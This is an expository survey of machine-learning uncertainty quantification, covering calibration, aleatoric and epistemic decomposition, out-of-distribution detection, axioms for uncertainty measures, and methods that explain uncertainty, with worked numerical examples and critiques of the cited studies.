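Suppose a common type of record has a 6% probability of occurring with the label "ill" and a 2% probability of occurring with "healthy". The model is then 75% confident that the patient is ill, and ε is 0.04/1.04, or about 3.8%. For a rarer record with probabilities of 0.06% and 0.02%, the confidence is still 75%, but ε is only about 0.04%. A small change in the population could reverse the second prediction, and a user could not tell this from the confidence alone.

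This "global" measure did poorly in a later comparison, *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). A "local" version, which perturbs each of the model's component probabilities separately, did better. Detavernier and De Bock compared both with six uncertainty measures on 14 small datasets, using naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class. They rejected predictions step by step, starting with the least reliable, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all rejection rates.

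With ordinary training data, local robustness was the best measure on six of the 14 datasets. When the researchers used only 50 training cases and corrupted each input value with a probability of 20%, it was best on nine.

The differences are small, however. Averaged over the 14 datasets, local robustness scored 88.7% with ordinary data, against 89.6% for an ensemble's total uncertainty. With scarce, corrupted data, it scored 84.2% against 83.4%. Robustness therefore seems to work slightly better than total uncertainty when the training data are poor, and slightly worse when they are good. Detavernier and De Bock also combined the local robustness ranking with an uncertainty ranking. In the ordinary setting, the combination matched or beat both rankings on eight datasets, but on four of those the fitted combination gave robustness zero weight. The experiments test only ranking, so they don't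 show whether robustness could provide calibrated probabilities.

### Judging accuracy and uncertainty together

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts* that uncertainty estimates should indicate the probability and size of an error, whether or not the case comes from shifted data. A common test checks whether uncertainty separates shifted cases from familiar ones. They consider this insufficient on its own, because a model should be confident about any shifted cases it handles well, and uncertain about rare cases from the original population if it does badly on them. They also recommend judging uncertainty together with accuracy, because a user can benefit either from fewer errors or from better warnings about them.

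An error-retention curve plots the average error against the share of the model's predictions that are retained. True answers replace the most uncertain predictions first, as if an expert had supplied them. A smaller area under the curve is better.

Suppose a model's squared errors on four temperature forecasts are 1, 1, 4 and 16. If its uncertainty estimates rank the errors correctly, the expert replaces the forecast with the largest error first, and the average error falls from 5.5 to 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0. The average height of the curve at these five points is 1.55. If the ranking is reversed, the average height is 3.95. A second model with half the squared error on every forecast but the reverse ranking would score about 1.98, so the expert would get better results from the first model with the correct ranking, even though it is less accurate.

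Mucsányi and colleagues found that two methods were clearly the best at distinguishing their own correct answers from their mistakes, but also made more mistakes. The two methods lost their advantage when the researchers instead measured accuracy after letting each method abstain on doubtful cases.

The benchmark of Malinin and colleagues uses natural shifts in weather forecasting, translation and vehicle movement prediction. In the weather task, the training data cover tropical, dry and mild temperate climates from September 2018 to early April 2019. The shifted test data cover snowy and polar climates from May to July 2019. For an ensemble of ten models, the typical temperature error rose from 1.5°C on familiar data to 2.4°C on shifted data, and accuracy at predicting precipitation type fell from 68% to 47%.

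A retention curve is calculated as if the expert were always right. It depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so a badly miscalibrated model can have an excellent curve. The area under the curve also doesn't show whether a model scored well because it made few errors or because it flagged them, so accuracy and ranking are worth reporting separately as well.

### Is detecting unfamiliar inputs a different task?

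Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs (out-of-distribution detection) use a classifier trained only on familiar data. They flag an input if the classifier is unsure of the label, or if the input's features, meaning the classifier's internal representation of it, are far from those of the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores of this kind can't solve the problem. Being unsure whether a photo shows a cat or a dog is different from being unsure whether it shows either. A classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an airplane if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

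Uncertainty scores can be high for images of familiar classes and low for images of unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photos show several objects, so high uncertainty about their label is justified. Uncertainty scores separated these photos from photos of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a test of 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

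Uncertainty scores based on distances between features can also fail. A network that had learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy represented dogs almost exactly like cats, because training had never required it to tell them apart. The distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to detect. For someone who wants to catch errors, it is useful for the model to flag an ambiguous photo, even of a familiar kind. Confidence about the airplane is still a failure, because any answer the model gives is wrong. But scoring a new input as familiar is harmless if the model can handle it. In one test by Li and colleagues, a language model scored more than 95% of the sentence pairs in another dataset, SNLI, as familiar. SNLI poses the same task as the training data, deciding whether one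 sentence follows from another, so many of those confident answers may well have been right.

An experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues supports the view that the tasks differ. The method that best detected corrupted photos measured distances between features, and the researchers had tuned it on the same level of corruption used in the test. It lost its advantage at the next level of corruption, and it couldn't separate correct from wrong answers on ordinary photos.

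Defenders of out-of-distribution detection could propose several repairs, and Li and colleagues respond to the main ones.

A model of the familiar data can estimate an input's probability density p(x), and one could flag inputs with a low density as unfamiliar. But the chance that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), which depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar data, so a density score can't distinguish them, even though the ratio is about 3,000 times higher at 2.

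One proposal is to use epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as the familiar data grow without limit, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with a simple classifier on top of fixed features, detection got worse with more training data. Their argument is weaker for flexible models, because even unlimited data from one region may not determine their predictions elsewhere.

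One possible remedy is to use larger models. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on more varied data generally helps. But even when a linear detector was trained on the features of a very large image model, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult test.

Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images improved its detection of new classes in most tests. This training also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted versions of familiar photos, which the network should have been able to classify. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar images that come later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly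 assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice.

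## Can a model's estimate of its own ignorance be checked?

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 50% risk of falling ill, and 500 of them do. The model is calibrated, but this doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Each patient may really have had a 50% chance of falling ill, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or half of them may have been certain to fall ill and half certain to stay healthy, and the model couldn't distinguish the two groups. Then the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and a better model would remove it.

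With one outcome per patient, the two cases look the same because in both, about 500 people fall ill in no pattern that the model can detect. Two independent outcomes per patient would distinguish the cases. The two outcomes would agree half the time if each patient had a 50% chance of falling ill, and always if each patient's outcome were fixed.

The course of a patient's illness can be observed only once, but some kinds of label can be collected more than once for the same case. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of deciding from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. If two doctors read each scan independently, how often they agree shows whether the model is uncertain because the scans are ambiguous or because it can't read them.

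### Higher-order calibration

A model has to output more than one probability to express the difference. A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. For the coin-toss patients, it should put all its weight on 50%, and for the patients with fixed outcomes, it should put half on 0% and half on 100%. An ensemble becomes a second-order predictor if we treat each member's probability as one possibility.

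Ahdritz and colleagues call such a model higher-order calibrated if, for every input x,

f(x) = the distribution of true probabilities among all inputs that receive the prediction f(x).

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the risk is 10% in group A and 50% in group B. A model that can't distinguish the groups is calibrated in the ordinary sense if it predicts 30% for everyone. To be higher-order calibrated, it must predict that each patient's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%.

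The usual way to split such a prediction into aleatoric and epistemic parts uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no event, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The split is

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, because it would remain if we knew the true probability. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much we expect to learn about the outcome by finding out the true probability. For "10% or 50%", the total is 0.88, of which 0.73 is aleatoric and 0.15 is epistemic.

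Any second-order predictor produces estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they may be wrong. If the predictor is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty among the inputs that receive the same prediction, and its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of those inputs' true probabilities from their mean. This holds because the predicted distribution of true probabilities matches the real one across those inputs, so any average calculated from the two distributions is the same. The proof needs no assumptions about the data.

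If we measure uncertainty by variance instead of entropy, two labels per case are enough. Two labels for the same case disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate is the average of p(1 − p). If outcomes could be repeated, 18% of pairs in A and 50% in B would disagree, or 34% overall. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.17. The total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which leaves 0.04 for the epistemic part. These numbers match the earlier split of the Brier score, where 0.04 was the value of being able to tell the groups apart.

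Checking an estimate based on entropy takes more labels per case. With k labels per case, one can check whether the model correctly predicts how often each combination of labels occurs. For k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. A model that passes this check exactly for some larger k is higher-order calibrated up to an error of at most (number of classes)/(2√k), on a scale from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question with 100 labels per case, this bound is 0.1. For ten classes and 50 labels per case, it is about 0.7, which guarantees very little.

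A developer can train a model to predict the combinations of labels directly, or start from an ordinary model, group the cases with similar predictions, and use the combinations observed in each group. For yes-or-no questions with two labels per case, about 1,000 cases per group are enough to get within 0.1 of the correct distribution of label pairs with 95% confidence. The number of cases needed grows very quickly with more classes and more labels per case.

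Ahdritz and colleagues tried the second approach on CIFAR-10H, the collection of small photos with labels from about 50 people each. They trained an ordinary network, sorted the photos into 100 groups by the network's top answer and confidence, and used half of the 10,000 photos for calibration and half for testing. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as they used more labels per photo, and using more than two clearly helped. The photos with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people identified easily, while those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

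The guarantee can't explain this success, because there are more than 12 billion possible combinations of 50 labels from ten classes and the calibration set had 5,000 photos. Real labels presumably vary much less than in the worst case the theory allows for. Ahdritz and colleagues also report the full higher-order calibration error, which matters because a model can estimate aleatoric uncertainty correctly while its predictions are badly wrong. For example, if every photo has an obvious answer, a model that is always certain of a wrong answer correctly reports zero aleatoric uncertainty.

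Repeated labels are available when several people can judge the same item, or when a small model learns from a large one that it can query many times. They aren't available for health outcomes, which occur once per patient, or for tomorrow's weather. Collecting more expert opinions can't replace observing the outcome more than once, as with the dermatologists and the biopsy. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that no method could tell the two cases apart without repeated labels.

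### A test that needs only one outcome

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion that can be tested with ordinary data. A second-order predictor is "epistemically calibrated" if, among the cases that receive the same distribution Ψ, the event happens with a frequency equal to the mean of Ψ:

P(Y = 1 | prediction is Ψ) = mean of Ψ.

Epistemic calibration is strictly stronger than ordinary calibration of the mean. Suppose an ensemble's average forecast of illness is 30% for each of 1,000 patients. For 500 of them, every member predicts 30%. For the other 500, half the members predict 10% and half predict 50%. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second fall ill, the average forecast is calibrated overall. But it is too high where the members agree and too low where they disagree, so the ensemble isn't epistemically calibrated.

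Hoarau derives what the paper calls an impossibility theorem: in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the distribution contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. Hoarau is responding to an argument by Jiménez and colleagues that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias. For example, ten straight lines fitted to curved data may agree closely and all be wrong. Scientists who treat an ensemble's spread as an error bar run into this problem (see the next section). According to the theorem, the spread of an epistemically calibrated model can't make up for such a bias.

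The paper restates the criterion in a way that seems to test the spread itself. The average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the actual frequency of the event should equal the variance of those forecasts. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) sorts cases into bins by every member's forecast and averages the absolute difference between the two quantities. With ten members, dividing each member's scale into five intervals would give almost 10 million bins, so Hoarau groups similar cases with a clustering algorithm instead. The estimate converges to the true error as the numbers of data points, members and bins increase.

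However, the spread cancels out of this test. Hoarau's own proof uses the identity

average of (r − forecast)² = (r − mean forecast)² + variance of the forecasts.

Subtracting the variance leaves only the squared gap between the frequency and the mean. In the ensemble above, the gap is 0.1 and the error is 0.01 in both groups, even though the members agree in one and disagree in the other.

The test therefore can't distinguish the two cases at the start of this section. Both sides of the comparison are 0 if every member predicts 50%, and 0.25 if half the members predict 0% and half predict 100%. Both ensembles pass, whether each patient's outcome is a 50/50 chance or already determined. Higher-order calibration implies epistemic calibration, but the reverse doesn't hold. Hoarau's criterion is better understood as a finer test of ordinary calibration, which checks whether the average forecast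 is right both where the members agree and where they don't. This is useful to know, and checking it requires only one outcome per case.

Hoarau compared methods on ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not", using photos from CIFAR-10. The table gives the average EECE over the ten tasks for each method the criterion is meant for.

| Method | Average EECE |
|---|---|
| DropConnect (switches off random connections) | below 0.005 |
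| Dropout (switches off random units) | about 0.01 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | about 0.01 |
| Bayesian network (Laplace approximation) | about 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | about 0.02 |
| Random forest | about 0.04 |

Bayesian logistic regression ranks low because of a single task, trucks, where its error was 0.24; its error on the other nine was close to zero. The ranking is also weak evidence of which method best estimates its own ignorance. Each class contains a tenth of the photos, so an ensemble whose members all predict 10% for every photo would have an error of zero.

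### Why training doesn't produce honest doubt

Proper scoring rules can be used to train a model to output true probabilities, but minimising a loss on ordinary labels does not train it to estimate its own ignorance. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain why in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. The problem affects several popular methods, including evidential deep learning, that train a network in this way to output a second-order distribution.

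They set two minimal requirements. The reported doubt should shrink as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the model should become certain of the true probability. The simplest loss draws a probability from the model's distribution, scores it against the outcome, and averages over the draws. With the Brier score, a distribution with mean m and variance v has the loss

(m − y)² + v.

Any doubt the model expresses about a probability increases its loss, with no offsetting reduction. After seven heads in ten tosses of a coin, the model minimizes its loss by reporting complete certainty that the chance of heads is 70%, just as it would after 7 million heads in 10 million tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove that this happens with any convex loss, including log loss.

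The standard remedy is to add a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a number λ that the developer chooses. Training then balances accuracy against this penalty on every example. With the Brier score, the best report for the coin becomes a bell curve around 70%, cut off at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about √(λ/2). For λ = 0.02 this is 0.1, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or 10 million times, so the developer's choice of λ sets the reported uncertainty regardless of the amount of data. Bengs and colleagues prove that the model is always certain if λ is too small, and never becomes certain of the truth if λ is too large. They expect sharper proofs to narrow the range of values in between, which their theorems don't cover.

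In the simulations, the model's estimate of its ignorance shrank with more tosses, evidently because the penalty applied once to the whole dataset instead of to every example. But the estimate still depended on λ. On a scale from 0 (certain) to about 10 (no knowledge), the estimate after 100 tosses of a fair coin was 0 for λ = 0.00001, 6.5 for λ = 0.1, 8.2 for λ = 1 and 9.7 for λ = 10.

The difficulty comes more from the labels than from minimising a loss. Bengs and colleagues note that the model has to learn a distribution over probabilities, but its training data contain only single outcomes. If each input has two labels, a proper scoring rule works again, because the model can predict how often both are positive, both are negative, or they differ. For the X-rays, the correct predictions are 25%, 25% and 50% if every scan is ambiguous, and 50%, 50% and 0% if every scan is clear.

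### What should a measure of ignorance look like?

If the data can't show whether a measure of ignorance is right, one can at least ask whether it behaves sensibly. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed a list of axioms for this, which later papers have adopted and revised:

- **A0:** No uncertainty is negative.
- **A1:** Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the model is sure of one probability.
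- **A2:** Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest if every probability is equally plausible.
- **A3:** Both rise (or at least don't fall) if the distribution spreads out around the same mean.
- **A4:** Aleatoric and total uncertainty rise (or at least don't fall) if the distribution moves towards 50% without changing shape.
- **A5:** Epistemic uncertainty stays the same if the distribution moves without changing shape.

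Mutual information violates A2, which requires a measure of ignorance to be highest when the model knows nothing. If every probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.28, and the split counts the other 0.72 as aleatoric. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model is sure that the probability is either 0% or 100% but finds both equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures conflict between possibilities more than ignorance. Mutual information also violates A5, which requires equally wide ranges of probabilities to get the same value. It is 0.04 when every probability from 30% to 70% is equally plausible, but 0.08 when the range is 45% to 85%.

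Wimmer and colleagues say that mutual information also breaks A3, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) repeats the claim, but it seems to be a mistake. Entropy is concave, so spreading the distribution around the same mean lowers the average entropy. The total entropy depends only on the mean, so it stays the same. Mutual information is the total minus the average, so it has to rise. The example from Wimmer and colleagues compares two distributions with different means, so it doesn't test A3.

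No measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict version of A3. When every probability is equally plausible, A2 requires epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum. Replacing each probability p by 100% with chance p and by 0% otherwise leaves the mean unchanged but increases the spread, so A3 requires epistemic uncertainty to rise above that maximum. Every measure must therefore violate at least one of these axioms, so a violation is not in itself a defect.

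Toure and Stephens give up A5 deliberately, and their measure inherits its violation of A2 from mutual information. They split epistemic uncertainty by class, giving class k the score

variance of p_k / (2 × mean of p_k),

and these scores add up to approximately the mutual information. Suppose half of an ensemble gives a rare disease a probability of 0% and half gives it 2%. The variance is the same as if they had said 40% and 42%, but the score is 41 times as high. A5 would forbid this difference, yet a doctor has good reason to care more about the disagreement over the rare disease. In a test on photos of the retina, deferring cases by the scores for the severe grades of disease reduced the risk of missing them by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance.

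*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) measures epistemic uncertainty about a predicted quantity by the size of the smallest region that holds, say, 90% of the model's belief. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the region has length 0.9. If the belief is concentrated in two narrow peaks at the ends, each 0.01 wide, the length is 0.018, although the variance is almost three times that of the uniform case. The paper avoids the conflict between the axioms by redefining "spread" as flattening, so that moving belief to the extremes no longer counts as spreading it.

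| Epistemic measure | Highest when all are equally plausible (A2) | Rises with spread (A3) | Unaffected by location (A5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | no | yes | no |
| Variance | no | yes | yes |
| Toure and Stephens's scores, added up | no | yes | no |
| Region size | yes | only if spread means flattening | yes |

All four satisfy A0 and A1. Among the alternatives for quantities, Goring and colleagues note that differential entropy (entropy for continuous values) can be negative and so violates A0. Their own measure of total uncertainty violates the spreading axiom. They defend this because an overconfident model's forecasts can get closer to the truth when the model becomes less sure.

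Another weakness of mutual information, described by Gillis and Trappenberg, is that it stays low when ensemble members give vague but different answers. Comparing the members in pairs picks up more of this disagreement. But the most sensitive pairwise measure can become infinite if one member assigns zero probability to an answer, and a bounded version is less sensitive.

Treating total uncertainty as the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric parts also causes a problem. Before a model has seen any data, both its total and its epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal and the parts add up to the total, the aleatoric part must be zero, even for a coin toss. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

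Their experiments show the two parts mixing in practice. The aleatoric estimate should stay below its true value and approach it as the training data grow, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they gave irregular polygons to models that classify rectangles, almost all the extra uncertainty in a Bayesian network appeared as ignorance, while in an ensemble it was split between the two parts. The Bayesian network's total uncertainty was also about five times as high as the ensemble's.

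One way to avoid subtraction is to replace the second-order distribution with a set of probabilities, without claiming that some are more plausible than others. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately for such sets. If a patient's risk is somewhere between 10% and 50%, epistemic uncertainty is half the width of the set, or 0.2. Aleatoric uncertainty is a range, from 0.1 to 0.5, because each risk in the set has its own distance from certainty. The paper's axioms differ from those of Wimmer and colleagues and include the requirement that enlarging the set never lowers the uncertainty. An older measure of epistemic uncertainty for such sets has good theoretical properties, but calculating it requires summing a term for every combination of classes, which is infeasible for a classifier with 1,000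 classes.

### Should ignorance answer to the world?

The choice of axioms depends on what epistemic uncertainty is, and researchers disagree about that. Bengs and colleagues argue that it has no "ground truth", because it is a property of the learner and not of the data. For example, giving a model more freedom to fit the data makes it more uncertain, even though nothing in the world has changed. Goring and colleagues go further and call their notion purely subjective. They want a definition that allows two forecasters to be equally confident even if one makes much larger errors. Defining epistemic uncertainty by the distance from the truth would rule this out.

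Ahdritz and colleagues want a model's estimate of its own ignorance to correspond to something outside the model. They object that Bayesian methods are usually justified by a long-run guarantee. With enough data, the model's beliefs converge on the truth, provided that the truth is among the possibilities the model includes. Developers can seldom check that condition for a neural network, and the guarantee doesn't establish how far to trust the beliefs before they converge.

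Both notions are coherent, but a purely subjective measure can't be wrong, so it can't be used to detect overconfidence in a model. Goring and colleagues instead use their measure of total uncertainty for this, which compares the model's forecast with the true distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution outside a simulation, and their main experiments supplied it. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a forecast needs an estimate that tracks actual errors. For choosing which data to collect, a subjective measure may be enough, and one can test it by checking whether the model improves.

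The disagreement is smaller when there are many similar cases. After seven heads in ten tosses of a single coin, how plausible a 60% chance of heads is depends on what one believed beforehand. But if a factory makes coins with different biases and a model has seen ten tosses of each, one can take all the coins that landed heads seven times, toss each many more times to measure its bias, and compare the measured biases with the model's distribution. The correct prior belief is then the mix of biases among the coins the factory makes.

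Even with repeated outcomes, someone has to decide what counts as the same case, so Gillis and Trappenberg's view that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention applies to this test too. In group A, half the patients are smokers with an 18% risk and half are non-smokers with a 2% risk. If a repeat means another patient with the same record, and the record doesn't mention smoking, the outcomes vary like draws from a 10% risk, and the whole variance of 0.09 is aleatoric. If a repeat could mean the same person again, 0.0836 would be aleatoric and 0.0064 epistemic. A hospital that can ask its patients whether they smoke has a reason to treat the 0.0064 as epistemic.

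## What does it mean for an uncertainty estimate to be interpretable?

An uncertainty estimate is interpretable if it refers to something definite, someone can explain where the uncertainty comes from, and its audience understands it. Suppose a screen shows a doctor a diagnosis followed by "uncertainty: 0.3". She may not know whether 0.3 is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, the disagreement within an ensemble, or something else. If she does know, she may still not know why it is 0.3 for this patient and 0.1 for the last one. Even if the developers have documented all of this, she may misread the number. Whether people understand such estimates is an empirical question, discussed in the next section.

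### What does the number refer to?

Trivedi and Nord want researchers to match the quantity they estimate, the justification for the uncertainty attached to it, and the kind of interval they report. They call it "construct drift" when researchers compute uncertainty about one thing and use it to support a conclusion about another.

Suppose blood pressure falls by an average of 12 mmHg among 100 patients who take a drug, with a standard deviation of 10. The 95% interval for the drug's average effect is about 10 to 14, and the one for the next patient's result is about −8 to 32. Both intervals are correct, but a doctor who expected the next patient's result to fall between 10 and 14 would be right only about 16% of the time. A regulator who took −8 to 32 as the interval for the average effect would conclude that the drug might do nothing, even though the average is 12 standard errors from zero.

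| Quantity | Justification | Suitable report |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the next patient | contains the result for 95% of patients in the long run | conformal prediction set |
| Average effect of the drug | contains the true average in 95% of repeated trials | confidence interval |
| Average effect of the drug | follows from prior beliefs and the data | Bayesian credible interval |
| Unknown settings of a physical system that one can simulate | approximates such beliefs, if the simulator is realistic | distribution learned from simulations |

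The two middle rows concern the same quantity, and their intervals may be identical, but one refers to repeated trials and the other to a belief. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of an alternative to probability in statistics, shows how much these interpretations can differ. Whenever a method expresses uncertainty about a fixed unknown as a probability distribution, it tends to give some false hypotheses a high probability. Suppose the drug's true effect is exactly 12, and a statistician's beliefs after each trial follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The hypothesis that the effect lies outside 11.99 to 12.01 is false, but the statistician gives it a probability of at least 99.2% after every trial.

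The review considers it a shortcoming of probability theory that a claim stated with 99.2% probability can be wrong every time the trial is repeated with the same drug. But across many drugs whose true effects are distributed as the statistician's prior assumes, hypotheses with a probability of 99.2% are true 99.2% of the time. Someone who relies on the number has to know whether it refers to repeated trials of one drug or to trials of many different drugs.

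### Does a valid estimate also have to fit the domain?

Trivedi and Nord judge estimates on three axes, all of which they consider necessary in scientific work:

- formal guarantees, such as a proof of coverage under stated assumptions;
- empirical reliability, meaning that the guarantee holds up on real or simulated data;
- correspondence with the structure of the domain, including conservation laws, causal relations and the limits of instruments.

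Trivedi and Nord take one of their examples of misuse from chemistry, where researchers often report the variance across an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty. They object that this variance has no guarantee and that researchers rarely test its coverage. Suppose ten networks predict a molecule's melting point, with a mean of 150°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The 2°C measures how much the prediction depends on random choices in training, but a chemist could easily mistake it for the typical error. If the training data contain no similar molecules, all ten predictions may be about 30°C too low for the same reason.

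The chemist can use held-out molecules to convert the ensemble's standard deviation into an interval for the measured melting point. For each held-out molecule, the chemist divides the absolute prediction error by the ensemble's standard deviation, then takes the conformal quantile of these ratios. If the quantile for 90% coverage is 6, a standard deviation of 2°C gives an interval of 150 ± 12°C for the new molecule. The 90% coverage holds only on average across molecules.

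Astronomers estimate a galaxy's properties from its brightness at different wavelengths. Conformal intervals for these properties can have the right coverage, but Trivedi and Nord complain that the intervals don't account for how stellar mass, dust and star formation are related. A galaxy can look red because it has stopped forming stars or because dust absorbs its blue light. Separate intervals for dust and star formation may include both heavy dust and no new stars, even if that combination would make the galaxy redder than it appears. An astronomer who only wants the star formation rate can use its interval alone, but studying how dust and star formation are related requires a joint region, because two separate 90% intervals may both be right for as few as 80% of galaxies.

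Trivedi and Nord go further and call an estimate "epistemically meaningless" if it has guarantees and passes tests but ignores how the physical system works. This is too strong when the goal is only prediction. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts in the population where the developer tested them does as well as those forecasts allow, even if the model contains no physics.

The claim is much more convincing when the user wants something that the tests didn't measure. Suppose hospitals send every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, and this care keeps their death rate to 5%. A model that gives these patients a 5% risk is calibrated, and a hospital can use it to predict the number of deaths. But a doctor would be making a serious mistake to send such a patient home because of the low estimate, since the 5% is the risk with intensive care. Further testing on the same hospitals'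 records would not expose the problem.

Measurement errors can cause the same trouble. If a thermometer always reads 2°C too high, intervals fitted to its readings can cover 90% of future readings but far fewer of the true temperatures. Physicists call this a systematic error. Trivedi and Nord point out that machine-learning researchers often model it as aleatoric noise, although it doesn't average out. They also mention battery forecasts that are calibrated on held-out data but fail under distribution shift because they ignore drift in use. Predicting more of what one has already tested therefore doesn't require correspondence with the domain. But deciding on an intervention, extrapolating to new conditions or estimating something that nobody observes directly takes knowledge of the domain, whether or not it is built into the model.

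### Tracing uncertainty to features

A user may also want to know where the uncertainty in an estimate comes from. Most explanation methods explain the prediction rather than its uncertainty, and they seem to work worst when the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of SHAP, a popular method that gives each feature a share of the prediction, in which up to ten irrelevant random features were added for every real one. SHAP assigned noticeably more importance to the random features when epistemic uncertainty was high. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) reports that SHAP's explanations are also less stable when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

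Uncertainty attribution explains the uncertainty instead, by dividing it among the features of the input. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, do this for the variance of an ensemble. They first explain each member's prediction in the ordinary way and then calculate how these explanations vary and covary across the members. Suppose two models predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure:

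| | Dose | Weight | Age | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in model 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Contribution in model 2 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models disagree about dose and weight, but the disagreements partly cancel, as they might if heavier patients in the training data usually got larger doses. The covariance between the two contributions is −2, and it counts twice. The parts therefore add up to the variance of the prediction:

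4 + 1 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 1.

Bley and colleagues prove that the parts always add up in this way if each model's contributions add up to its prediction.

Most users would rather see one number per feature than a matrix of pairs, and there are two ways to get one. Keeping only each feature's own variance gives 4 for dose and 1 for weight. Adding half of the shared part to each variance gives 2 for dose and −1 for weight, which sum to the correct total. Weight therefore adds to the uncertainty in the first summary and reduces it in the second. Both summaries are accurate, because the two models disagree about the effect of weight, and this disagreement offsets part of their disagreement about dose. A display that shows only one summary should specify which.

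Other methods use Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all possible orders of revealing the features. According to *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), the quantity one chooses to divide among the features determines which aspect of uncertainty the result explains. This quantity could be the model's errors or the width of its prediction intervals. The features that drive an outcome's average can be entirely different from those that drive its variance. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) tests this on simulated data where five features affect only the variance and five others affect only the mean. For both the mean and the variance, the Shapley values of the irrelevant features stayed close to zero.

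### What would make the model sure?

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would make the model more certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, proposed the first such method for uncertainty, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). It works as follows:

1. Train a second, generative model that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, z, and rebuilds the input from z.
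2. Compress the uncertain input to get a starting value for z.
3. Rebuild an input from z and calculate how uncertain the prediction model is about it.
4. Adjust z to reduce the sum of this uncertainty and the distance between the rebuilt input and the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sum hardly falls any more, then display the differences from the original.

The generative model keeps the changes realistic. Without it, a search can make a classifier certain about an ambiguous handwritten digit by adding what looks like random noise. For tabular data, Antorán and colleagues give the example of telling loan applicants they would have been approved if their age were −10.

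"Getting a CLUE: A Method for Explaining Uncertainty Estimates" tested whether CLUE finds real sources of uncertainty by training another generative model on real data and treating it as the truth. The paper drew artificial data from this model, trained a prediction model on them, and checked whether CLUE's changes reduced the true uncertainty or the prediction model's actual errors. Across five datasets and both kinds of uncertainty, CLUE had the best trade-off between this reduction and the size of the change in four of ten comparisons, and a rival method that replaces selected features was best in four others. CLUE did better on images of digits, which have 784 pixels, than on the smallest table, which has four columns.

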